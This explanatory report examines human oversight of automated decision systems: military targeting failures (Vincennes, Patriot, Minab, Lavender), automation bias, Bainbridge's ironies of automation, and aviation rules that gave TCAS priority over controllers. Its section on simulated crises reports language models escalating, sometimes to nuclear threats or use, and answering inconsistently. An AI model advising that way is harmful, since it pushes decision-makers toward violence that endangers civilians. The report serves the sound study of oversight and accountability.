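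A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If another method, also 99 percent accurate, examines the 20 flagged tracks in the original example, it will flag nearly all the hostile ones as hostile and will wrongly flag only about one innocent track in every ten such batches.

### Iran Air 655

The US Navy's investigation of the *Vincennes*, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, confirmed that the ship's Aegis system had shown Iran Air Flight 655 correctly. But one crew member reported that the airliner was sending a military code associated with F-14 fighters. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The investigators thought the operator had left the reading device pointed at the airport, where it could have picked up a military aircraft, while the airliner flew on.

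The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time. After learning of a possible air threat, the captain had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire. In the last minute, a crew member wrongly called out that the aircraft was descending, an error the investigators attributed to stress and unconscious distortion of the data. The missiles killed all 290 people on board the aircraft.

Supporters of automation can fairly cite this as a case in which people erred despite correct instrument readings. But Aegis only measured height, speed and transponder codes, and people decided what the aircraft was, so the case does not show that software would have classified it correctly. An automatic mode that relied on course and speed could also have treated an aircraft flying towards the ship as a threat. A less ambitious remedy was to improve the displays, since the ship's large screens did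 not show altitude and officers had to read it from small numbers elsewhere.

### The Patriot incidents

On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both of its crew. The British board of inquiry found that the battery's software had misclassified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because the jet's flight path fitted the system's broad criteria. The Tornado's identification transponder was not working, probably because its power supply had failed. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew had no direct link to a headquarters with a wider view of the airspace.

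The crew had about a minute to decide. According to the board, the crew's training had focused on generic threats rather than on those in Iraq or on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

On April 2, a Patriot battery misclassified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. According to Scharre, an officer had ordered the launchers to a ready state without realising that the system was in automatic mode and would fire. Between the two shootings, an American F-16 pilot had attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to the plane.

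The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and had probably destroyed every one. But coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, or some 4,500 per missile. The panel estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units had observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely error could occur. If one observation in a million led to a mistaken shot, for example, three million would lead to about three.

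The panel also criticised operating procedures that were largely automatic and training that taught crews to trust the software. Both suited a heavy missile attack, but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had also performed badly. The panel noted that exercises had already revealed this fault, but nobody had fixed it.

### The school at Minab

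Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. The Maven Smart System, an American targeting platform, was in use that day. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combines radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture, matches targets to the best-placed units and proposes how to attack them.

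No published inquiry has established what part AI played in the strike on the school. A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the nearby compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The US government rejected the findings. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released the results of its own investigation, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

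Information about that investigation comes from officials speaking to reporters. In March, The Washington Post (2026) confirmed that preliminary findings pointed to an American strike and probably to an intelligence error. The school had once been part of the naval base next door, but satellite images show that a wall had separated them since 2015. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that some analysts had noticed the changes, but that the main targeting database still listed the site as military.

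Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed the strike on people working from old information. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), people involved in the internal review later told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site as a target and that some staff had trusted its recommendations too much. They also said that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site. Both accounts can be true, because software that draws on a wrong record will pass the mistake on. Neither account suggests that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

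If these accounts are right, a test of Maven's ability to recognise buildings would not have revealed the problem. Testers would have had to compare a sample of the database with recent images. By O'Connor's account, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If 1 percent of the records behind such a list were out of date, about ten of the sites would be wrong. Checking 1,000 sites for half an hour each would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts, who could do much of the work before a war begins. Software could also help. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal to compare target lists automatically with public maps and send any mismatch to a person.

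The Minab strike was part of the context for the September 16 hearing, where witnesses doubted that human approval is enough. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, appears to have hosted the hearing. The commission's witnesses on military AI included Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Feldstein told O'Connor that a design flaw can have outsized effects when software does so much of the work of combining intelligence. The hearing gathered testimony but did not investigate the strike, so it is evidence of what experts fear but not of what went wrong in Minab.

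### Language models in simulated crises

Software that proposes how to attack can influence a decision well before anyone picks a target, and researchers have tested how language models behave at that stage. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models run eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed with details of the scenario.

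The concern remains with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne set frontier models against each other as leaders of rival nuclear states. The norm against using nuclear weapons did not restrain them. Threats more often provoked escalation than made the other side yield, and under pressure the models reduced their violence but never made concessions or withdrew.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording and put every question to eight models five times, shuffling the options each time. They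 collected about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 percent of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but it also chose no escalation most often, in 58 percent. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three models choose nuclear options more often.

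The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time. This is a problem for any legal review, because a system that passed a scenario once might choose differently the next time. Consistent choices would not necessarily be good ones, though, and these questions have no agreed right answers. It may even be sensible to give different countries different advice.

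Multiple-choice questions also differ greatly from real staff work, in which officers can ask for more information or propose an option not on the list. Jensen and colleagues did not give the same questions to people, so the percentages do not show whether models are more warlike than human advisers. By December 2026, some of the eight models were no longer their makers' strongest.

### What a fair comparison with people would measure

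People misidentify targets too. In August 2021, American drone crews and analysts watched a white car in Kabul for about eight hours and decided that its driver was preparing a bombing. The driver was an aid worker who had been loading water containers, and their strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Arkin argues that even an imperfect machine could save lives if people make such mistakes often enough.

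Human analysts outperform Maven in the best-known figures. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. Maven's figure fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field. A single percentage also does not separate missed tanks from tractors mistaken for tanks, so it cannot be used in a calculation like the one for radar tracks.

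A fair test would give people and software the same sensor data, the same amount of time and the same mix of hostile, civilian and decoy objects. It would count wrongful attacks separately from missed targets. It should also test people working with the software, since most forces would use it that way. The test would have to reproduce their workload as well, because an officer who spends only seconds on each recommendation, as some reportedly did in Gaza, can do little to check it.

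Testers also need cases in which they know the truth. Past attacks are a biased source, because investigators seldom learn whether the people an army decided not to attack were fighters. They may also learn little about the attacks that did happen. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, not whether a person or a machine decides. An American official told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the Minab school had been hit. The United States had begun building the capacity for such checks under a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, for which the Pentagon hired about 166 people, according to Lawfare.

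The error rate per attack is also an incomplete measure, because a machine that makes many more attacks possible can cause more wrongful ones even at a lower error rate. If people choose 100 targets and get 4 percent wrong, they make 4 wrongful attacks. Software that gets only 2 percent wrong but chooses 1,000 targets makes 20. Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress that Maven had proved itself in the Iran war, citing the speed of targeting and a fourfold increase in users, neither of which measures accuracy.

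Hitting more targets could save lives overall by ending a war sooner, as supporters might reply, but the Iran campaign is poor evidence for this. American commanders reported in July that they had mostly exhausted their list of targets, yet the fighting was still going on in late November.

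## Deciding what the human still does

Institutions that automate a decision usually keep a person nearby to catch the machine's mistakes. The number of mistakes that person catches depends on what they know, how long they have and how many decisions reach them. Institutions can choose from four main roles for this person, and a system can combine several.

| Role | What the person must know | Time it takes | How failure shows |
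|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The evidence for the action, and what might contradict it | Seconds to minutes per action | Nearly everything gets approved, or a queue builds up |
| Vetoing within a time limit | The same, plus which actions to look at first | No more than the time limit allows | Wrong actions go ahead while nobody is looking |
| Setting limits in advance | How the system behaves, and what could enter the area while it is on | Hours or days beforehand | The system stays within its limits and still does harm |
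| Supervising many systems | The state of each one, and which is in trouble | Little on a good day, far too much when several fail together | Problems go unnoticed or arrive faster than one person can handle |

Approval and a veto differ most when the reviewer is absent. Suppose software proposes 80 attacks an hour and the reviewer leaves the desk for five minutes. If each attack needs approval, six or seven proposals wait. If each goes ahead unless someone stops it within 30 seconds, about six happen without review. A veto is therefore safest for actions that people can reverse. In air traffic control, a veto may also give pilots conflicting instructions from the software and the reviewer, so they need to know which to follow. In the 2002 Überlingen collision, one crew followed the controller and the other followed its collision-avoidance system.

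A commander who clears an area for automatic fire from noon to one o'clock has to foresee everything that could enter it in that hour. If an ambulance arrives at half past twelve and the software misidentifies it as an army truck, no alarm will sound, because the system is still within its limits.

A controller who supervises four automated sectors, each with ten aircraft, has little to do on a normal day. But if all four run the same software, one fault could leave that controller with 40 aircraft, about twice the FAA administrator's limit for one sector.

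### Whether people check what a machine tells them

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on it in a military setting, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly or wholly obscured aircraft. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

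Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with a recommendation. Because the recommendations were random and right half the time, they would disagree with a participant's answer in about half the rounds. If participants switched only when the recommendation disagreed with them, they switched in nearly half of those cases. They had no way of knowing that the recommendations were no better than guessing, and it was not foolish to take advice, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing themselves.

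Trust in AI did not rise steadily with experience. The predicted rate of switching after advice from an algorithm was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. A short introductory course might therefore make reviewers more trusting without making them better at finding mistakes, although the experiment compared different people and did not train anyone.

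Skill at the task also helped. Participants who got every practice aircraft right switched 18 percent of the time after advice from an algorithm, compared with more than 25 percent of the time for those who got none right. Professional analysts might resist bad advice better than the public did, but they work long shifts under orders, conditions a survey cannot reproduce.

People can also ignore useful output from a machine. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that special operations troops in Somalia found the first version so useless that they disconnected it. During a later raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. More than half of Maven's detections were still wrong at that stage, so a good reviewer would have had to reject most of them and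 still act on that one.

### Automation leaves people the hardest moments

Automation bias affects people who are given a recommendation. A controller who has to take over from a failed machine has a different problem, which *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described in factories and power plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who then faces emergencies without the routine work that used to prepare people for them.

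Studies of process plants found that experienced operators bring a process to a new setting smoothly, in a few steps, while beginners overshoot and have to correct themselves. Skills fade without use, so someone who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner when they take over, at a moment when the plant is already malfunctioning. Operators also need a mental picture of what the process is doing and is about to do. In manually controlled plants, some operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture, but someone who has been monitoring and must act immediately has to act without it.

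The human monitor also cannot simply pay closer attention. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Alarms help, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Some plants made operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

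She went further and called monitoring impossible. If an institution installs a computer because the computer decides better and faster than a person, the person monitoring it cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) repeats her point that monitors need skill, because without it they would not know what to look for.

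For some tasks, a decision can be much easier to check than to make. Finding the best route for 19 aircraft is difficult, but a controller can see at a glance that two of them will cross 1,000 feet apart. A proposed target is harder to check, because the picture on the screen may not show who is in the building.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows how badly things can go when people must suddenly take over from automation. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew put an airworthy aircraft into a stall. It hit the water less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. Elish (2019) writes in *Moral Crumple Zones* that some commentators found the crash especially tragic because the fatal error would have been easy to correct.

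The time available to a sector controller depends on how the machine was controlling traffic before it failed. An agent that resolves every conflict two minutes ahead may never lose separation, but if it stops working, the controller has as little as two minutes to understand the traffic. The controller has much longer if the agent meets the safety standard that Hawk and Falcon failed in the tests by Carvell and colleagues, because the aircraft then stay apart without further instructions. Bainbridge's figure of 15 to 30 minutes comes from industrial plants and may be too long for a sector, but anyone who names the controller as the fallback should measure the equivalent time for that sector.

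Switching off is also safer in some settings than in others. A factory can often shut down, and a force choosing targets for a planned campaign can usually stop attacking while people work out what went wrong. But aircraft in flight still need control, and a ship that switches off its missile defence during an attack may be hit. Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within seconds required a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the system if designers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

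### Eighty targets an hour

Having a human approve each action avoids the sudden takeover, but the human needs enough time to check each one. Suppose a reviewer receives 80 suggested targets an hour. At 20 seconds each, the reviewer can check them all in about 27 minutes. That is long enough to confirm that an image shows a building, but not to find out who uses it or how old the record is. At four minutes each, the reviewer checks only 15 in the first hour, leaving 65 waiting. With one reviewer, either approval becomes a formality or the force loses the machine's speed.

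More reviewers can solve much of this. Six people spending four minutes on each target can review 90 an hour, and this delays each target by only a few minutes. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson says that Maven went from handling about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it included large language models. Reviewing 5,000 targets at four minutes each would take 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 42 people. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an assessment in which about 20 people using the software matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. An army that saves that many staff can assign 42 people to review targets.

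CSIS also argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making them worse. Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, said staff used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. At that rate, a target that took an hour got less than two minutes of analysis. Software that collects the data could therefore leave staff more time for judgement even while the whole process gets faster.

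Whether the human still exercises judgment depends on what the force does with the time AI saves. Manson describes an army artillery targeter, sceptical at first, who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea of why the machine had flagged each target. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, as saying that humans will "always make final decisions" on what to shoot. A human could meet that standard, as the artillery targeter would, without understanding why a target was flagged.

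Checking a computer's decisions can also add more work than the computer removes. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and had to check the computer as well.

### Lavender

The most detailed allegations that human approval became a formality come from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. According to the extract in Longreads (2024), officers did not have to check why Lavender had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the target was male.

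The investigation drew on six intelligence officers and reported that the number of people marked reached 37,000 at its peak, according to a summary by Utrecht University. Abraham says in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that the software rated more than two million residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that the army treated anyone above a chosen threshold as a member.

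The army had approved wide use after a random sample suggested that Lavender was 90 percent accurate, according to the sources quoted by Ynetnews. If that means 90 percent of the people it marked were militants, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not, and checking that a target was male would have caught only the women among them.

The officer who spent 20 seconds on each target said he handled dozens a day. Fifty targets at that rate take 17 minutes, while an eight-hour shift would have allowed more than nine minutes for each. He may have had other duties, but the number of recommendations does not by itself explain why he spent so little time on each. Another officer described constant pressure to supply more targets. If the rules required no further check, the officers who skipped it were not necessarily biased towards the machine.

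The Israeli military (IDF) calls the central claims false. Its statement (IDF, 2024; last updated October 2026) describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. By its account, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander then decides on the strike after weighing the expected harm to civilians in that case. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one.

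The two accounts could both be partly true, because the military mainly describes its rules and the officers describe what they did, but they contradict each other on whether software rated people as likely militants. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, notes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used by the Israeli military relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Such flaws would make independent checks more important, but the finding does not show how thorough those checks were. The military could settle much of the dispute by releasing records of how long each review took and how many suggestions analysts rejected.

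### Two standards for human control

Under American policy, the design of a weapon must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate it when they use force. Many campaigners and governments prefer "meaningful human control", a stricter standard under which a person must understand a use of force and be able to prevent it. That person needs to know what the target is, who is nearby and how the weapon will behave when it arrives, and must have enough time and a working means to stop the attack.

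According to Just Security, the American standard requires the people who authorise and operate a weapon to follow the law of war, safety rules and military doctrine, but it does not require constant control. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances and that the wording was deliberately flexible. Just Security considers the rival phrase equally ambiguous because governments have not agreed on what it covers.

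The same weapon can meet one standard and fail the other. A ship's crew that switches Phalanx to automatic during a missile attack has used its judgement about when and where the gun may fire, which can satisfy the American policy. This use would fail a strict reading of meaningful human control, because nobody on board can assess each shot, but it would meet a looser reading, because the crew knows what the gun fires at and can turn it off.

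A reviewer who approves a target in 20 seconds is in the loop and can prevent the attack, but does not understand it well enough for meaningful control. Under the American standard, a commander could argue that approving the software and its threshold beforehand was the required judgement. That flexibility is useful for defending ships, but it also makes the standard hard to fail. Meaningful control is harder to assess when a drone loses contact on its way to a vehicle its pilot chose, because the pilot understood the attack but can no longer prevent it if a school bus pulls up alongside.

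### Who takes the blame

A person with a nominal role can still take the blame when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation, even though the operator had only limited control over the system.

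Elish's main example is the Three Mile Island accident. Headlines blamed human error, and the presidential commission wrote that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. The operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the gauge they relied on was misleading. Managers had also put up with a faulty filter for weeks instead of shutting the reactor down. Elish argues that blame went no further than the operators, though she does not claim they were blameless.

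She applies the same argument to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver's job was to watch for rare failures in a car that mostly drove itself, a task Bainbridge thought people could not do for long.

Military lawyers can reply that responsibility extends beyond the operator to commanders and states. A commander who orders an attack is responsible for that order. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are also liable if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing war crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The Hague Convention of 1907 separately makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do and can oblige it to pay compensation, even if no guilty individual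 is identified.

These rules weaken the claim that nobody would be responsible for an autonomous weapon, but they leave gaps. Command responsibility depends on crimes by subordinates, and software cannot commit a crime. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be liable if a drone swarm broke the law while hunting down the scattered remains of a tank formation. Holding a state responsible often requires its cooperation, and the United States rejected the UN mission's findings on Minab.

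Elish's point would hold even if the law assigned responsibility perfectly, because it concerns whom investigators and the public actually blame. An institution can guard against misplaced blame by recording who chose the software's threshold, who set the number of targets expected each day and who decided how many reviewers to employ. An inquiry could then identify those people as easily as the officer who clicked "accept".

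### Measuring whether the role is real

Rejection rates are the easiest evidence to collect. If a system is wrong on 100 of every 1,000 targets and its reviewers reject only 20, they must be approving at least 80 mistakes. A higher rate proves less, because reviewers who reject 100 may have found all the errors, or they may have rejected at random and caught only about ten.

Testers can tell these cases apart by seeding the system with suggestions they know to be wrong, such as a school that an old record lists as a barracks, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airport security runs a similar test by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage. In live targeting, the software would also need a lock to prevent any seeded target from being sent to a weapon.

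The number of seeded errors limits how low a miss rate the test can demonstrate, by the same formula that applies to accident-free flight hours (r ≈ 3/n). A team that catches 30 out of 30 could still be missing up to 10 percent, and it would have to catch 300 out of 300 to show that it misses less than 1 percent. If one suggestion in 50 is seeded, the team needs 15,000 reviews to see 300 errors, which takes 1,000 hours at four minutes per review. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it. Testers can reduce that risk by telling reviewers that the seeded errors exist and revealing each one right after the decision.

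The time spent on each decision shows whether the reviewer could have checked it at all. A few long reviews can raise the average enough to hide hundreds that took three seconds, so the log should show the full distribution of review times and whether the reviewer opened the underlying images. Seeded errors, which are planted to test reviewers, can also help set a minimum review time. If reviewers catch 40 percent of them in 20 seconds, 85 percent in four minutes and 87 percent in ten, four minutes is a reasonable minimum because more time adds little.

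The equivalent test for a controller who supervises an automated sector is to switch off the agent without warning in a simulator. Testers can time how long the controller takes to name every conflict that needs action, and compare that with how long the traffic stays safe without intervention. They should repeat the test near the end of a quiet shift, when attention is likely to be lowest.

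## Getting approval from aviation regulators

Aviation authorities have given a machine's instructions priority over a controller's only once, to prevent midair collisions. They did so 47 years after the crash that started the search for a collision-avoidance device. Putting a machine in charge of a whole sector would require much larger changes to the rules. SMART, the AI planning tool that American flow managers began using in September 2026, has needed far fewer changes because it only makes recommendations.

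### How collision avoidance came to outrank the controller

In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, where controllers were not separating traffic, and all 128 people aboard died. Engineers began looking for a device to warn crews directly, but early designs worked only if both aircraft carried the same costly equipment. A collision over San Diego in 1978 killed 144 people. In 1981 the FAA settled on TCAS, which detects any aircraft with an ordinary transponder, the radio that answers radar signals.

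In August 1986 a light aircraft strayed into controlled airspace at Cerritos, near Los Angeles, and hit an airliner coming in to land. The crash killed 82 people. The next year Congress required the collision avoidance system TCAS II on airliners with more than 30 seats by the end of 1991, a deadline it later moved to the end of 1993. TCAS II can advise a climb or descent only if it receives the other aircraft's height, which the light aircraft at Cerritos had not been transmitting. The FAA therefore also required height-reporting transponders around busy airports. Europe required collision avoidance systems on larger airliners from 2000, and ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, did so worldwide from 2003.

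The mandates did not make clear what a pilot should do when the device's instruction conflicted with a controller's. In January 2001 a Japanese controller confused two Japan Airlines jets and told the wrong one to descend. Its TCAS issued an instruction to climb, but the captain followed the controller. The other jet was also descending, following its own TCAS advisory. The jets, with 677 people on board, passed less than 150 metres apart. Japan asked ICAO to clarify the rule, but no change had taken effect 17 months later, when the same kind of conflict led to a collision.

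On the night of July 1, 2002, a DHL cargo Boeing and a Russian Tupolev carrying many schoolchildren were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Swiss company Skyguide controlled that airspace from Zurich. One controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of the conflict warning system and the main telephone lines. The controller noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept descending, and the controller, who didn't know that the Boeing was descending too, repeated the instruction to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

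German investigators found that the controller had acted too late and that the Tupolev's crew had flown against their TCAS advice. The investigators also found the international and national rules incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions and the crew's lookout as the main protection against collision, and TCAS as an additional aid.

In November 2003 ICAO made it explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre against it. The change also covered controllers. When a crew reports that it is responding to an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. Once the aircraft leaves its clearance to follow the advisory, the controller is no longer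 responsible for separating it from other aircraft that the manoeuvre affects.

Giving TCAS priority over the controller was acceptable for several reasons. It takes priority for well under a minute, when the controller's separation of the aircraft has failed or is about to fail. The devices on the two aircraft coordinate their advice, and a controller who cannot see that advice may unknowingly contradict it. Airlines had about a decade of experience with TCAS by then, and pilots could still refuse an advisory that would, for example, fly them into a mountain. The Überlingen collision had shown that leaving the priority unclear could be worse than choosing either the controller or TCAS.

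The software also needed correcting, because the Boeing's device had kept advising a descent although both aircraft were descending. Version 7.1 is better at detecting this and reversing its advice, and a European mandate required it on all the airliners it covered by December 2015. Since 2009 some Airbus aircraft have also had an autopilot that can fly the manoeuvre, though the pilot can override it. Regulators thus extended the machine's role in steps, each for the same narrow task.

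### What the law would have to change for a machine controller

A clearance is permission for an aircraft to proceed under conditions that air traffic control sets. ICAO's definition refers to an air traffic control "unit" rather than a person, so it does not by itself rule out software. But the licensing rules are written for people. A European controller must be at least 18, hold a medical certificate and pass a language test. In the United States, the FAA's safety oversight office issues controllers' credentials.

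Lawmakers could deal with this in two ways. They could treat the software as equipment belonging to a licensed controller, who would remain responsible for every clearance. That requires the least new law, but a controller with no time to check the clearances would become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for errors they could not prevent. Or lawmakers could approve the automated service and hold the organisation that runs it responsible. Licensing the software as if it were a human controller would not give anyone a duty to fix it. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety supports the second approach in one respect, because it warns against treating AI as if it were a person.

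The organisation would then need a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the change is safe enough. In Britain and the European Union, a provider must notify its regulator of a change to its systems. If the regulator decides to review the change, the provider cannot put it into service without approval. The FAA runs American air traffic control itself, so one part of the agency oversees another. Its air traffic safety manual, the *ATO SMS Manual* (2026), defines safety as a state in which the risk of harm is acceptable. An AI system therefore does not have to be free of risk, but someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and sign to accept it.

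Learning software makes that evidence harder to produce. Under the usual standard for ground systems, DO-278A in the United States and ED-109A in Europe, developers trace each requirement through the design to the code and the tests, so an inspector can find the line of code that enforces the 5-mile minimum. A neural network's behaviour comes from numerical weights set during training, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Hawk, the Project Bluebird agent that follows written rules, largely avoids this problem, although it failed its test on safety.

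The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, wants developers of learning systems to show that the training data cover the conditions of use, that the trained model performs well on new data, and that the system can detect when it is outside its operating limits. EASA sorts AI into three levels: assistance to people (level 1), teaming with people (level 2), and advanced automation (level 3). Its first detailed regulatory proposal, published in November 2025, covered only levels 1 and 2. A system that controlled a sector without a person approving its clearances would probably be level 3.

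In its roadmap, the FAA separates AI whose behaviour is fixed before use from AI that keeps learning in service, and favours starting with simpler, lower-risk uses. A fixed model is much easier to approve because the software controlling the traffic is the same software that examiners tested. The UK Civil Aviation Authority has based its AI strategy on five principles, including safety, transparency and accountability, that the British government set for all regulators. These principles cover what a developer should address but don't specify how many errors per flight hour would be acceptable.

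The government would also need to address liability for a machine's mistakes. Americans can sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, and in December 2025 the government accepted liability for the January 2025 collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport, which killed 67 people. It did so partly because a controller had not followed the procedures for visual separation. Because software is not an employee, the families of people killed by a machine's mistake would have to show that someone was negligent in building, approving or supervising it, and the law exempts many policy decisions from such claims. Congress could close this gap by making the government liable for the machine's errors as if a controller had made them.

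Responsibility can be unclear even between human organisations. In 2006 a court in Konstanz held Germany liable to the Tupolev's owner for the Überlingen collision, although Skyguide, a Swiss company, had been controlling the aircraft, because Germany had never validly transferred control of the airspace to Skyguide. Germany appealed, and the two sides later settled. Anyone who hands a sector to a machine run by a contractor should therefore establish beforehand who would be liable for an accident.

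International recognition matters less for a sector inside one country. A state makes its own rules there and must tell ICAO where they differ from the international standards. Neighbouring centres would still have to agree on how to exchange traffic with the machine, and foreign crews would need to know that its instructions are binding. ICAO's rules apply directly over the high seas, and the United States controls air traffic over large areas of the Atlantic and Pacific. Oceanic traffic is comparatively orderly and might suit a machine, but using one there would first require international agreement.

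### SMART, from competition to national use

SMART needed none of these changes. It combines about 200 streams of data, including airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will exceed capacity. It then recommends different routes or departure times. If the schedules would put 23 aircraft in a sector that should hold no more than 19, SMART might recommend that two of them leave five minutes later and two others fly around the sector. The FAA calls it a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems.

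Officials have given different figures for how far ahead the FAA's AI system could predict conflicts. According to Quartz, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy spoke in April 2026 of flagging them up to 45 days out. Daleo reported in *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* that officials envisioned predictions up to six months ahead. A forecast that early can reveal an overfull schedule but not the position of a particular thunderstorm, so the plan has to change through the day.

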